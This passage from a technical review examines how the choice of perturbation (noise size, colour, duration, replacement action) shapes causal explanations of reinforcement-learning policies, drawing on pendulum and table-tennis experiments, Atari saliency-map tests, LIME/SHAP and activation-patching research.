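The method needs episodes of equal length, but a table tennis episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, or when a missed ball drops below the table, usually between steps 125 and 135. Kekić and colleagues fill the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. At step 115, a recorded zero for every variable therefore nearly always means that the robot hit the ball, and other values mean that it missed. A tau map could predict the return from this pattern even though the zeros are a consequence of the hit. The researchers concentrate on the period around contact, which largely avoids the problem, but colours in later columns may reflect the padding more than the policy.

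The small size of the effects is also a concern. The fitted slope between Z and the return is 0.0013. In the slides from Kekić and colleagues, the colour scales of the six displayed tau maps have positive and negative labels with magnitudes between 0.001 and 0.01. If those are in the units of Z, an episode with the best labelled value in all six maps at each of 150 steps would have a predicted return only about 0.007 higher than an episode with the worst. A perfect shot earns 1 and a miss earns less than zero. Unless the slides rescale the maps, or the maps for velocities and pressures contribute far more, the summary accounts for very little of the difference between good and bad episodes. The patterns could still be in the right direction, as the missed balls suggest.

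Linear TCR gave a coarser picture of the same data. Its largest weights fell just before and during contact, so it showed when the robot's movements matter most, but not which ball positions or joint angles are difficult.

### Which claims rest on the perturbations

The policy's actions don't affect a pendulum's starting angle or the path of an incoming ball. Whether a claim about either is true therefore doesn't depend on the shifts the experimenter adds, and ordinary episodes are enough to test it. Testing a claim about what would happen if the policy acted differently requires some form of intervention. The table groups the main findings by these two kinds of claim.

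| Finding | Evidence besides the summary | Can ordinary episodes test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A does better when the rod starts on the right | Average returns of −28.01 and −30.38 | Yes |
| Policy B lets the rod tip over in one direction | The rod's position over time | Yes |
| Outside balls and balls that bounce near the net are harder | Positions of 400 missed balls | Yes |
| More negative torque would help Policy B | The direction in which the rod falls | No |
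| Swinging the arm forward too early lowers the return | None beyond general physics | No |
| A higher, further-out racket raises the return | Positions of the missed balls | No |

The best-supported findings, in the top half of the table, show that nTCR can draw attention to real features of a policy, including one nobody expected. But they are weak evidence about whether its causal explanations depend on the perturbations, since a method without perturbations could have led to the same discoveries.

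Only the findings in the bottom half could change with the perturbations, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Ordinary episodes would not settle them. For example, a fast ball may both force the robot to swing early and be harder to hit back, in which case early swings would go with low returns even if they did no harm. Random shifts can break this link by making some swings earlier for reasons unrelated to the ball, but only to the extent that brief changes in muscle pressure alter the timing of the swing. The tau map does not separate timing variation caused by the shifts from variation caused by the ball.

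### One size of perturbation for each task

Kekić and colleagues chose the size of the shifts for each task by finding the point where performance begins to drop, because they wanted a clear signal that would still preserve the policy's core behaviour. The experiment with variances of 0.1, 1 and 10 supports the need for a clear signal, since recovery was worse when the shifts were weak. It did not test whether strong shifts disrupt the policy's behaviour, because the synthetic systems have no behaviour to disrupt.

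The researchers had therefore already run both tasks at several disturbance sizes. They used those runs only to choose a size, and the case studies contain one summary of each kind per policy at that size. The shape of the distribution, the independence of the draws and the disturbed steps also stayed the same for each policy. In the case studies, the researchers did not test whether a summary learned from one kind of disturbance predicts the return under another. The held-out episodes for checking the fits, 10% of each data set, came from the same distribution as the training data.

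Kekić and colleagues published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. Its abstract and slides present the same two tasks, with no second distribution of perturbations. An appendix or an exchange with reviewers could still contain a small sensitivity experiment. ML Anthology's list of Armin Kekić's publications included no follow-up as of July 2026.

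The computing time required could explain why table tennis has no second data set. Collecting the episodes took about 3,400 core-hours, or a little over a second of computing per episode, and fitting the summary took another five hours on a high-end graphics processor. The pendulum data take only about 150 core-hours per policy, so a cluster with 100 free cores could collect a complete second data set for one policy in an hour and a half.

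## Experiments that vary how actions are disturbed

Kekić and colleagues fitted their summaries to one kind of disturbance per task, but researchers who train policies have compared kinds of action noise in thousands of runs. They wanted to find which noise helps a policy learn, not to explain a finished policy. Their measurements are still relevant because they show how far a system travels, and how much return it loses, when the form of the disturbance changes.

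### White, pink and red noise

A learning algorithm has to try actions that its current policy would not choose. In tasks with numerical actions, it usually does so by adding random noise. The default is white noise, a new draw from a bell curve at every step, which is also what the pendulum experiment used. Coloured noise has a power spectrum of the form

S(f) ∝ f^(−β)

where f is frequency and S(f) is the strength of the waves at that frequency. White noise has β = 0, pink noise β = 1 and red noise β = 2. The higher β is, the more the slow waves dominate, and the longer a push in one direction tends to last.

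A program makes coloured noise by generating white noise, rescaling its frequency components and restoring the original variance. Each draw follows the same normal distribution whatever the colour, so changing the colour varies the correlation between successive shifts without varying their typical size.

Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is an older way to produce lasting pushes. Each value keeps most of the previous one and adds a small random change:

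x_t = x_t−1 − θΔ·x_t−1 + σ√Δ·ε_t

Here ε_t is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. With the common settings θ = 0.15 and Δ = 0.01, each step keeps 99.85% of the previous noise value. If the noise starts at zero, its standard deviation takes about 119 steps to reach σ. White and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with the same nominal σ therefore differ in size as well as correlation, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret.

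### Why slow pushes move a system further

In many physical systems, the effects of actions add up. A torque changes velocity, which in turn changes position. If a position sums its pushes and nothing corrects it, 50 independent pushes of typical size σ mostly cancel and move it about 7σ, while 50 identical pushes of size σ move it 50σ.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, showed this with a simulated robot arm that had no trained policy and moved on noise alone. They ran 100 episodes of 50 steps with each colour of noise and recorded how far the gripper got from its starting point. The average maximum distance was 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red, although all three had the same variance. Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues (2021) had also found that the type of noise strongly affects both the return and the range of states visited under purely random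 policies.

Moderately correlated noise sometimes covers a space better than strongly correlated noise. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) simulated points that moved on noise alone for 10,000 steps in a square 2,000 units wide. The white-noise paths stayed near the centre, because independent pushes of size 1 typically move a point only about 100 units along each axis in that many steps. The red-noise paths tended to get stuck at the edges, and colours between β = 0.5 and β = 1 spread the points best. López and colleagues add that white noise would do better in a smaller space and red noise in a larger one.

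The largest gap in the pendulum data is that they contain almost no lasting pushes. Even moderate correlation between successive shifts would fill it. If each shift had a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the typical size of a shift stayed the same, about 1,700 of the 100,000 vectors would average at least one standard deviation in a given direction over all 75 steps. The data would then include fewer examples of rapid jitter.

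The colour of a disturbance also depends on what the action controls. If the table-tennis simulator adds up the policy's pressure changes, independent shifts at each step accumulate into a pressure error that drifts slowly until the policy corrects it. The muscles would then receive something closer to red noise, while the same kind of shifts reach the pendulum's motor as white noise.

### How a policy's corrections change the picture

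The colour of the noise matters less when a competent policy is correcting the error than when the noise acts alone. The table shows how much less in the toy system used throughout, where the policy removes a fraction k of the position error at each step. It gives the typical error when each push has size 1.

| Fraction corrected per step | Independent pushes | Steady push | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
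| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0, after 50 steps | 7.1 | 50 | 7.1 |

The colour of the shifts matters more when the correction is weaker, so two policies for the same task can differ in how much their explanations depend on the perturbations. Policy B, which fails to hold the rod upright, may well be more sensitive to the colour than Policy A.

*Pink Noise LQR* (Hollenstein et al., 2024) gives an exact result for fixed linear policies in linear systems with quadratic costs. The colour of the noise changes the expected cost but not the expected trajectory. The expected cost is the cost of the undisturbed system plus a noise cost, which does not depend on the starting state and dominates only near the goal.

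In the toy system with k = 0.5, starting 100 units from the goal gives a total cost of about 13,300. Twenty steps of random pushes of typical size 1 add less than 80 to that on average, whatever the colour of the noise. When the system starts at the goal, the noise causes all of the cost, so its colour matters.

Plots of the average path under two colours of noise would look the same, even though the average returns differed. The pendulum is roughly linear only near upright, so the result applies to balancing, which is where Policy B goes wrong, but not to the swing-up.

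### Noise on partly trained policies

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons, with 14,400 training runs. It tested every combination of six tasks, four learning algorithms, five noise sizes, three schedules for reducing the noise, and two noise types (white Gaussian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck), with 20 random seeds for each.

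Its measurements are more similar to the explanation experiments than its purpose suggests. At 100 points during each run, the researchers paused training and ran the current policy in two separate sets of episodes, one with noise and one without. They did not train the policy on these episodes, so each noisy set recorded a fixed policy under random disturbances. They measured the return and how evenly the visited states covered the possible states.

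On a pendulum swing-up task, with noise kept at full strength throughout training, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise gave wider coverage than white noise by 1.22 standard deviations and a lower return under noise by 1.15 standard deviations. When the trained policies were tested without noise, their returns did not differ significantly between the two noise types.

The comparison is limited as evidence about explanations because the researchers tested each policy under the noise it had trained with. The gap could therefore come from the noise during testing, the noise during training, or both. The similar noise-free returns make a large training effect less likely, but policies with equal returns can still behave differently. Testing every policy under both types of noise would separate the two effects. Part of the gap may also arise because the two types of noise differ in size at the same nominal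 σ.

The direction of the effect depends on the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise reduced coverage because it was more likely to topple the robot, which ends the episode.

Larger noise also tended to increase coverage and reduce the return under noise. Across all six tasks, the rank correlation of σ with coverage was 0.56 and with the return under noise was −0.55. For the pendulum, the correlations were 0.77 and −0.83. Hollenstein and colleagues conclude that size usually matters more than type for how well a policy learns. For the pendulum, size explained 11.5% of the variation in learned performance and type only 0.9%, but this comparison depends on the range of sizes, the largest of which was 17 times the smallest.

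The study also unintentionally changed the shape of the noise, because the software clipped it at −1 and 1. At σ = 0.5, about 5% of Gaussian draws exceed those limits, but at σ = 1.7 about 56% do, so most actions receive noise of exactly −1 or 1. The pendulum's motor also has a limit, so strengthening the shifts there will change their effective shape too.

#### Equal returns, different states

Results from another task in the study cast doubt on the common practice of choosing the size of a disturbance by the return it produces. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers first drove the car with noise alone. White noise with σ = 0.6 gave an average return of −30.2, and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with σ = 0.5 gave −30.4. Despite these similar returns, when the researchers trained policies with each type of noise, only the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck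 noise led to successful learning.

The reward penalizes force, so two kinds of noise that apply similar force reduce the return by similar amounts, whether or not they move the car anywhere useful. Matching a second perturbation distribution to the first by the drop in return, the measure Kekić and colleagues used, could therefore produce two data sets that seem equally disrupted but cover different states.

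### What the training results do not show

Researchers disagree about which colour of noise is best for learning. In *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (2023), Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues found that pink noise significantly outperformed white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on a wide range of tasks, and they recommended it as the default. López and colleagues compared seven noise types on 12 tasks. Moderately correlated noise had the best average scores, and red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise had the worst.

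López and Cruz then recommended red noise after 6,000 runs on four robot tasks. Agents learned about as well with red noise as with pink, and the robot moved more smoothly. They suggest that red noise worked well because their episodes lasted only 50 to 100 steps, compared with up to 1,000 in standard benchmarks. Most of the gain over white noise came from one task, in which the success rate averaged over training rose from 0.55 to 0.66. No colour of noise led to a significantly higher success rate than white noise at the end of training.

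These rankings don't measure which noise gives the most accurate explanation. Noise helps learning when it leads to rewards the policy has not found yet, while an explanation needs disturbances that show what a finished policy's actions do. López and Cruz also found that the colour of the noise used late in training made no significant difference to learning, probably because their algorithm reduces the noise as the policy improves. Colour may matter more when an experimenter adds full-strength shifts to a finished policy's actions.

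They limited the slowest waves so that red noise would not turn into a nearly constant offset within an episode. This limit would be a drawback in an explanation experiment, because a worn motor produces just such an offset and an engineer worried about wear would want to keep those waves.

### Random actions in place of the policy's own

Other methods temporarily replace the policy's actions. Suppose a position in the toy system starts at the goal and receives independent random pushes of variance 1 for n steps. A policy with k = 0.5 keeps correcting the position if the pushes are added to its actions, but if they replace its actions, the position drifts until the policy takes over again. The table gives the total expected cost, including the recovery.

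| Steps disturbed | Pushes added | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 21.3 | 141 |
| 32 | 42.7 | 539 |

Doubling the length of a long stretch of added pushes doubles the cost, while doubling the length of a long stretch of replaced actions roughly quadruples it. The two methods agree for a single step at the goal, but they measure increasingly different things as the stretch gets longer. Adding pushes tests how well the policy handles disturbances, while replacing actions tests how much the system depends on the policy.

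Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, build a measure of important moments on replacement. The criticality of step t is the expected loss of return if the agent acts at random for n steps from t onwards:

c(t, n) = E[R | policy acts throughout] − E[R | random actions from t to t + n − 1]

R is the sum of rewards from step t, with later rewards counting for less. The random actions are drawn uniformly from all available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen. To estimate c, the researchers save the game at step t, run it once normally, and rerun it at least ten times with different random actions, adding runs until the estimate is precise enough.

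They tested two trained agents on each of two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider, with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They compared criticality with how strongly the agent's network prefers its best action to its worst, which is quick to compute. In Beamrider, one random action by the agent trained with the A3C algorithm had little effect unless this preference was strong. Sixteen random actions usually lowered the return even when the preference was weak.

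A longer disturbance does not always have a larger effect. For one of the Pong agents, the 95th percentile of the loss was smaller after 32 random actions than after 16 at nearly every level of preference. The researchers found that random actions could leave the agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after regaining control. In some cases, this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

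Duration also affects how well criticality separates important moments from unimportant ones. For the same Pong agent, short disturbances reduced reward only slightly, even at moments of strong preference, while long ones reduced it substantially, even at moments of weak preference. The difference between strong-preference and weak-preference moments was clearest at intermediate durations. Grushin and colleagues relate criticality to preference separately for each duration n and do not rank the same moments at every n, so their plots cannot show how much the ranking changes with duration.

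Some change in measured criticality seems unavoidable when n, the number of consecutive random actions, changes. If 32 random actions start 20 steps before the ball reaches the paddle, they include the moment of contact, so the starting step will look critical even if a single wrong move there would be harmless. A plot of criticality over time therefore spreads importance backwards by up to n steps.

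Criticality measures something narrower than its name suggests. If the policy is about to make a mistake, a random action may be no worse, so the criticality is low or even negative. The network's preference can still be strong at such moments. In Beamrider, the preference just before the agent was destroyed was among the top 5% of sampled values in 47% of the A3C agent's games and 22% of the other agent's. An engineer looking for errors only in that top 5% would have missed many of them.

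### Ranking decisions by what replaces them

Any method that ranks decisions by replacing them has to specify the replacement. It can be a random action, a fixed default such as doing nothing or repeating the previous action, or the action the policy considers worst.

The toy system shows that changing the default can reverse a ranking. Two moments under the policy with k = 0.5 give an example. At the first, the position is 4 and the previous action was −4. At the second, the position has been 0 for some time and the previous action was 0. The table shows how much the total cost rises if the experimenter replaces one action.

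| Replacement | Position 4 | Position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 16 | 0 |
| Repeat the previous action | −5.3 | 0 |
| Random action between −4 and 4 | 23.1 | 7.1 |

When the replacement action is "do nothing", the decision at position 4 looks much more important than the one at position 0, where the replacement has no effect because the policy already does nothing. When the replacement is "repeat the previous action", the decision at position 0 ranks higher, and replacing the decision at position 4 improves the outcome because the previous action happens to lead straight to the goal. Random replacement makes both decisions look important.

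Grushin and colleagues give a similar example, in which the more critical of two situations depends on how a replacement action is scored. In both situations, the policy has 21 actions and picks one that earns 100. The other 20 actions each earn −100 in the first situation, while in the second the rewards of all 21 are evenly spaced from −100 to 100. Replacing the chosen action with a uniformly random one loses about 190 on average in the first situation and 100 in the second, so the first is more critical by expected loss. The second is more critical by the variance of the reward, which is about 3,667, compared with 1,814 in the first. They also rejected replacing the chosen action with the one the policy rates worst, because they found that this action may not be bad, in which case the method overlooks a critical moment.

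Grushin and colleagues describe EDGE, a method that ranks actions without replacing them. It trains a separate model on many episodes to predict the final reward and then examines which actions influenced the prediction. To evaluate the ranking, however, the evaluators put random actions at the highest-ranked steps and treat a larger fall in reward as a sign of a better ranking. Grushin and colleagues object that this test detects unimportant steps with high ranks but not important steps with low ones. The test also favours rankings that suit random replacement, and the toy example suggests that another replacement could favour a different ranking.

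A related approach trains a second network, called a mask, to pick the steps at which random actions do little harm, and treats the remaining steps as important. The result depends on which actions replace the policy's own and on how strongly training rewards the mask for covering more steps. Redundancy can also make the result vary between training runs. If a policy has two chances to correct an error and needs only one, the mask can safely randomise either chance but not both. It may mark the first as important in one run and the second in another, although the policy has not changed.

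### Letting the agent wander first

Disturbances can also be used only to move the agent into new states. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) run the policy to a random point, then let a second, exploratory policy choose the actions for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then takes over again, and people watch a video of what it does. Because the exploratory policy uses only permitted actions, every state it finds is reachable in that environment.

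The researchers tested this with people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The agent moved through a simple world of four connected rooms, and had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Each participant watched ten videos and then answered ten questions. One group saw ordinary episodes from the training room, another saw episodes with moments that the agent treated as decisive, and the third saw exploratory episodes. In one task, the agent started in an unfamiliar room and people picked out its real behaviour. In the other, it could start in any of the four rooms and people predicted whether it would succeed.

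| Videos shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three options | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | 4% | 63% |
| Decisive moments | 15% | 64% |
| After exploration | 36% | 69% |

In the first task, people who watched the exploratory videos did significantly better than the other two groups, but their 36% accuracy is hardly above the 33% expected from guessing. In the second, the differences were not significant. The groups were small, with ten people each in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second.

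The 4% is more informative than the 36% because people who guess do much better than 4%, so the ordinary videos must have misled their viewers. One of the wrong options showed an agent that always succeeds, and people who had seen only successes probably chose it. They seem to have applied an accurate account of one room to another room it did not cover. A reader of a heat map could easily make the same mistake about disturbances missing from the data.

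This method also involves arbitrary choices about how long the exploration lasts and which states it aims for. Frost and colleagues aimed for an even spread over all reachable states, using a hand-written explorer that would be hard to build for a complicated robot. They did not vary either choice in the user study. They also expect the method to fail when the physics changes everywhere, because the agent would then behave differently even from a familiar state. A motor losing power is such a change, so covering many states would not be enough to predict its effect.

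### Which choices matter

The evidence is uneven across the choices an experimenter makes.

| Choice | Evidence that it changes what happens to the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Coverage and return under noise in six tasks | Shown |
| Correlation over time | Distance travelled under noise alone; exact costs for linear policies | Shown |
| Duration of random actions | Expected loss in two Atari games | Shown |
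| Replacement action | Constructed examples and brief reports | Suspected |
| Adding or replacing | Toy calculation | Suspected |
| Shape | Varied only as a side effect of limits on the action | Suspected |
| States reached before the policy resumes | One small user study with mixed results | Suspected |

These experiments showed effects only on the states an agent reaches and the return it loses. None of them fitted a causal summary, so any effect on the explanation is an inference. That inference is strongest for correlation over time, because lasting pushes take a system to states that independent pushes rarely reach, and because the earlier calculations produced opposite explanations when only the correlation changed. It is weaker for the size of the disturbance, since a flexible summary fitted to strong shifts may still describe weak ones correctly if the data include enough of both.

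## What other perturbation-based explanations show

Researchers in neighbouring fields have fitted explanations to perturbed systems, and some then checked those explanations with a second kind of perturbation. They perturbed a network's inputs or internal activity rather than its actions. Their results therefore apply to causal summaries of policies only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

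### Blurring the screen of an Atari player

An agent that plays Atari games receives the screen as an image and chooses a joystick move. A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the screen on which the choice depends. To make one, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of the screen, ran the network again and measured how far its output moved:

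S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the screen, I′ is the same screen blurred around the pixel (i, j), and π gives the network's raw scores for the possible moves. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel produces the map. The method uses a blur rather than a solid patch because a patch adds information as well as removing it. For example, a grey square might raise an image classifier's confidence that a picture shows an elephant.

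In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it. When Greydanus and colleagues applied their method to the network's estimate of future reward, the far left of the wall suddenly lit up and stayed lit for about 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode". To test the method on a case where they knew the answer, they added pixels to the screen that gave away an expert's move. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts spot agents that relied on this hint.

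In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. More direct experiments backed only three of these claims. One of the other 43 was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to refute by experiment.

They then turned three popular kinds of claim into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis specified which objects were salient, what the agent had supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. To test these, they changed the game itself, using versions of the Atari games that let an experimenter move any object, and recomputed the maps. They made one kind of map by blurring, one by masking whole objects, and one from the network's gradients.

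If a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, moving the whole wall sideways should move the bright patch on the saliency map with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location. They trained their own agents, so this does not directly refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about theirs. The agent may also have rarely encountered tunnels in the new positions during training. If so, it could still be true that the agent aims at the tunnels it usually makes, which would be a local explanation in the sense used for causal summaries.

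The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse, usually because it died early, yet the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in an undisturbed game. Across all three kinds of map, no correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was stronger than 0.29. (The paper's text describes most of the correlations for object masking as insignificant, while its table gives tiny p-values for three of the four, but they are weak either way.) The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would hurt the agent's performance.

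The third test is the most instructive for causal summaries, because a pattern in ordinary play mostly disappeared when the researchers intervened. With the blurring method, enemies nearer to the player were more salient in ordinary play. The correlation between salience and distance was highly significant for all five enemies, ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one was significant. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play probably produced most of the original pattern.

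This case is fairly close to the pendulum because these agents are also reinforcement-learning policies, and the checks changed the state of the game, as a push on the motor changes the state of a pendulum. But a saliency map concerns a single decision and which parts of the input the policy uses, whereas a causal summary concerns the return of a whole episode. Interpreting a saliency map can also involve inferring a concept such as "aiming" from pixels, a step the pendulum maps don't really need because their variables are already an angle, a velocity and a torque.

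### Hiding pixels in black or in noise

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, came closer to the missing experiment by making saliency maps with one perturbation and scoring them with another, using the same agents throughout. To score a map, they covered the whole screen and uncovered about 1% of it at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. They recorded how quickly the network's output for its original move recovered. They did this on 1,000 screens from each of four games, once with the covered pixels black and once with them set to random values.

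One of the methods slides a solid square across the screen and records how the output changes. The table gives its scores for two of the games when the output is the network's estimate of future reward. The baseline is a random map, which ranks the pixels by chance.

| Game | How the map was made | Score with black pixels | Score with random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
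| Pac-Man | Grey squares | About the same as a random map | 2.98 |
| Pac-Man | Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Frostbite | Grey squares | About the same as a random map | 3.54 |
| Frostbite | Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Maps made with black squares did well when checked with black pixels, but worse than chance when checked with random pixels. Changing the squares from black to grey reversed the result. SARFA, a method that looks for pixels that matter specifically to the chosen move, behaved similarly. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns.

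No method did well on every test, and poor tuning does not seem to be the reason. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected for good average scores across both kinds of hidden pixels. The most consistent method, which hides random parts of the screen, scored considerably lower than methods suited to a particular test. Blurring, which some methods use to avoid choosing a colour, was also sensitive to the type of perturbation. Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps "only analyze how sensitive the agent is with regard to specific types of perturbation".

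They also found that replacing the weights in a network's output layer with random ones changed the maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues surprisingly little, although that layer largely determines the move. Using black circles instead of blurred ones did not help, but the maps became much more sensitive to the weights when the formula measured only the change in the chosen move instead of the changes in all moves. Two researchers could therefore perturb a system in the same way and still get different explanations because they summarised the response differently.

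This benchmark is the closest published parallel to fitting a causal summary with jitter and testing it with steady pushes, but it probably exaggerates what would happen with a policy's actions. No Atari game produces a screen of random pixels, and a network's response to one may have little to do with how it plays.

### The neighbourhoods of LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining single predictions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog". LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches blacked out, and fits a weighted sum of the patches to the classifier's outputs, counting copies more if they are closer to the original. The fitted weights are the explanation. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to define a patch's importance as the average change in output when that patch is added, taken over every order in which the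 patches could be added. A common version of SHAP computes this by fitting a weighted sum to the outputs for altered copies, much as LIME does, but it uses a different rule for how much each copy counts.

A photograph with only two patches shows why the choice of copies matters. Suppose two classifiers output 1 for "dog" and 0 otherwise. One needs to see both patches to output 1, and the other needs only one. The table shows the importance of either patch under three procedures.

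| Classifier | Remove the patch from the full image | Add the patch to a blank image | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both patches | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Needs either patch | 0 | 1 | ½ |

All of these numbers are correct for the changes they describe. SHAP gives the same answer for two classifiers that work differently, while the other two procedures give different answers from each other for each classifier. LIME's answer depends on how quickly its weights fall with distance from the original image. For the classifier that needs both patches, LIME gives ½ if all four copies are weighted equally and approaches 1 if the blank copy has almost no weight.

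Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalised this point in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and covering parts of the input, all fit a simple model g to a complicated model f near a particular input. The methods differ in how they measure error and in their neighbourhood, which is the probability distribution of the altered inputs. Their theorem concerns what happens when the neighbourhood changes. Let G be the class of simple models, such as all weighted sums, and define

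gap(f, G) = min_g∈G max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

where ℓ is the error at input x. The gap is the largest error of the best simple model when every input counts. However well a simple model fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least this gap. The proof is short. Since g belongs to G, its error must reach the gap at some input, and a neighbourhood that contains that input is enough.

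The theorem is informative only if the gap is greater than zero, meaning that no model in G matches f everywhere. Fit is measured by the largest error in a neighbourhood, not the average error, and the second neighbourhood can lie anywhere, so its inputs may never occur. When f belongs to G, the gap is zero and one explanation can be right in every neighbourhood, just as an exact reduction is right for every perturbation.

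The proof doesn't require f to be a classifier, so it also covers the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curved return. For shifts between −1.5 and 1.5, even the best line is off by 0.84 somewhere, so the line that fitted the two-point shifts perfectly had to fail elsewhere in that range.

Mathematically, LIME is the closest of these cases to nTCR, since both fit a simple model to a complicated system under a chosen distribution of perturbations. They differ mainly in scope. LIME explains one prediction, so its users expect a local answer, while an nTCR heat map that covers ten million episodes looks like a description of the whole policy.

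### Patching the activity inside a network

Activation patching perturbs a network partway through its computation by copying part of the internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes in the expected way, researchers usually conclude that the copied part carries the information in question.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that patching may put a network in a state it never enters by itself. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first neuron's value from the state (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that, with enough combinations, this kind of patching produces a state outside the natural region unless that region is a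 box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. They also tested three common methods on real networks, and each produced states measurably different from the natural ones.

Some of these divergences are harmless, though that depends on the claim the experiment is supposed to support. If a patch changes the activity only in directions that don't affect the next layer's output, the rest of the network computes what it would have computed anyway. But a claim about individual connections within that layer could still be wrong, because their separate contributions change even though the total stays the same.

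Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show a harmful case. Four numbers h₁ to h₄ feed into three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. Inputs of type A produce the state (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₁ or u₂. Inputs of type B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activates no units. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average difference between the two types, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the network answers "A".

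The experiment does not show how the network represents A, although it appears to. Both u₁ and u₂ are still zero, and the answer comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. When they replace the patched state with the nearest mixture of natural A states, the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation. That check is less decisive than it seems, because the mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural state either.

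A hidden pathway can also change the network's behavior in contexts the researcher didn't test. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces "A" when a separate context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the patched network gives a third answer, "C", which the unpatched network never gives in that range. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this, and testing every context is usually infeasible.

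Their remedy is a penalty on unnatural states. It applies to methods that learn which directions of activity to patch:

L = ½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched state, and h* is the average of natural states in which the variables of interest already have the values the patch was meant to produce. The penalty is small when the two states are close together and point in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. When Grant and colleagues used a modified form of the penalty in small artificial tasks, patches learned on one group of classes worked better on another group. They warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

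Patching is less like action perturbation than the Atari tests are, because it changes a system's internal computation rather than its actions. But patching's failures show, as the saliency tests do not, that an intervention can produce exactly the predicted result through a route the system does not normally use.

### Possible states and familiar states

Perturbing a pendulum's motor torque has an important advantage over blurring a screen or patching a layer, because the perturbed episode contains only states that the rod can reach, as long as the total torque stays within the motor's limits. The simulator computes each new state from the previous state and the torque, so another controller that issued the same torques would produce the same motion. Atrey and colleagues criticise pixel changes for lacking this guarantee of reachable states, because such changes bypass the process that draws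 the game's screen.

So if two causal summaries of a policy disagreed, nobody could dismiss the disagreement as the network's reaction to nonsensical inputs. In that respect, the evidence from images and internal activity makes the danger for policies look greater than it is. That evidence is still relevant, because neither the theorem about neighbourhoods nor the example with two patches relies on impossible inputs.

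Pushes may take a policy to states that are reachable but that it rarely met in training, where its network could rely on units that are inactive in ordinary episodes. This is probably a minor problem for the pendulum, which has only two state variables and starts at every angle. The table-tennis robot has far more variables, and its training almost certainly didn't cover every combination of them. A policy with memory raises another problem, because a series of random shifts could give it a history that its own choices would never have produced, even if each state along the way looked normal.

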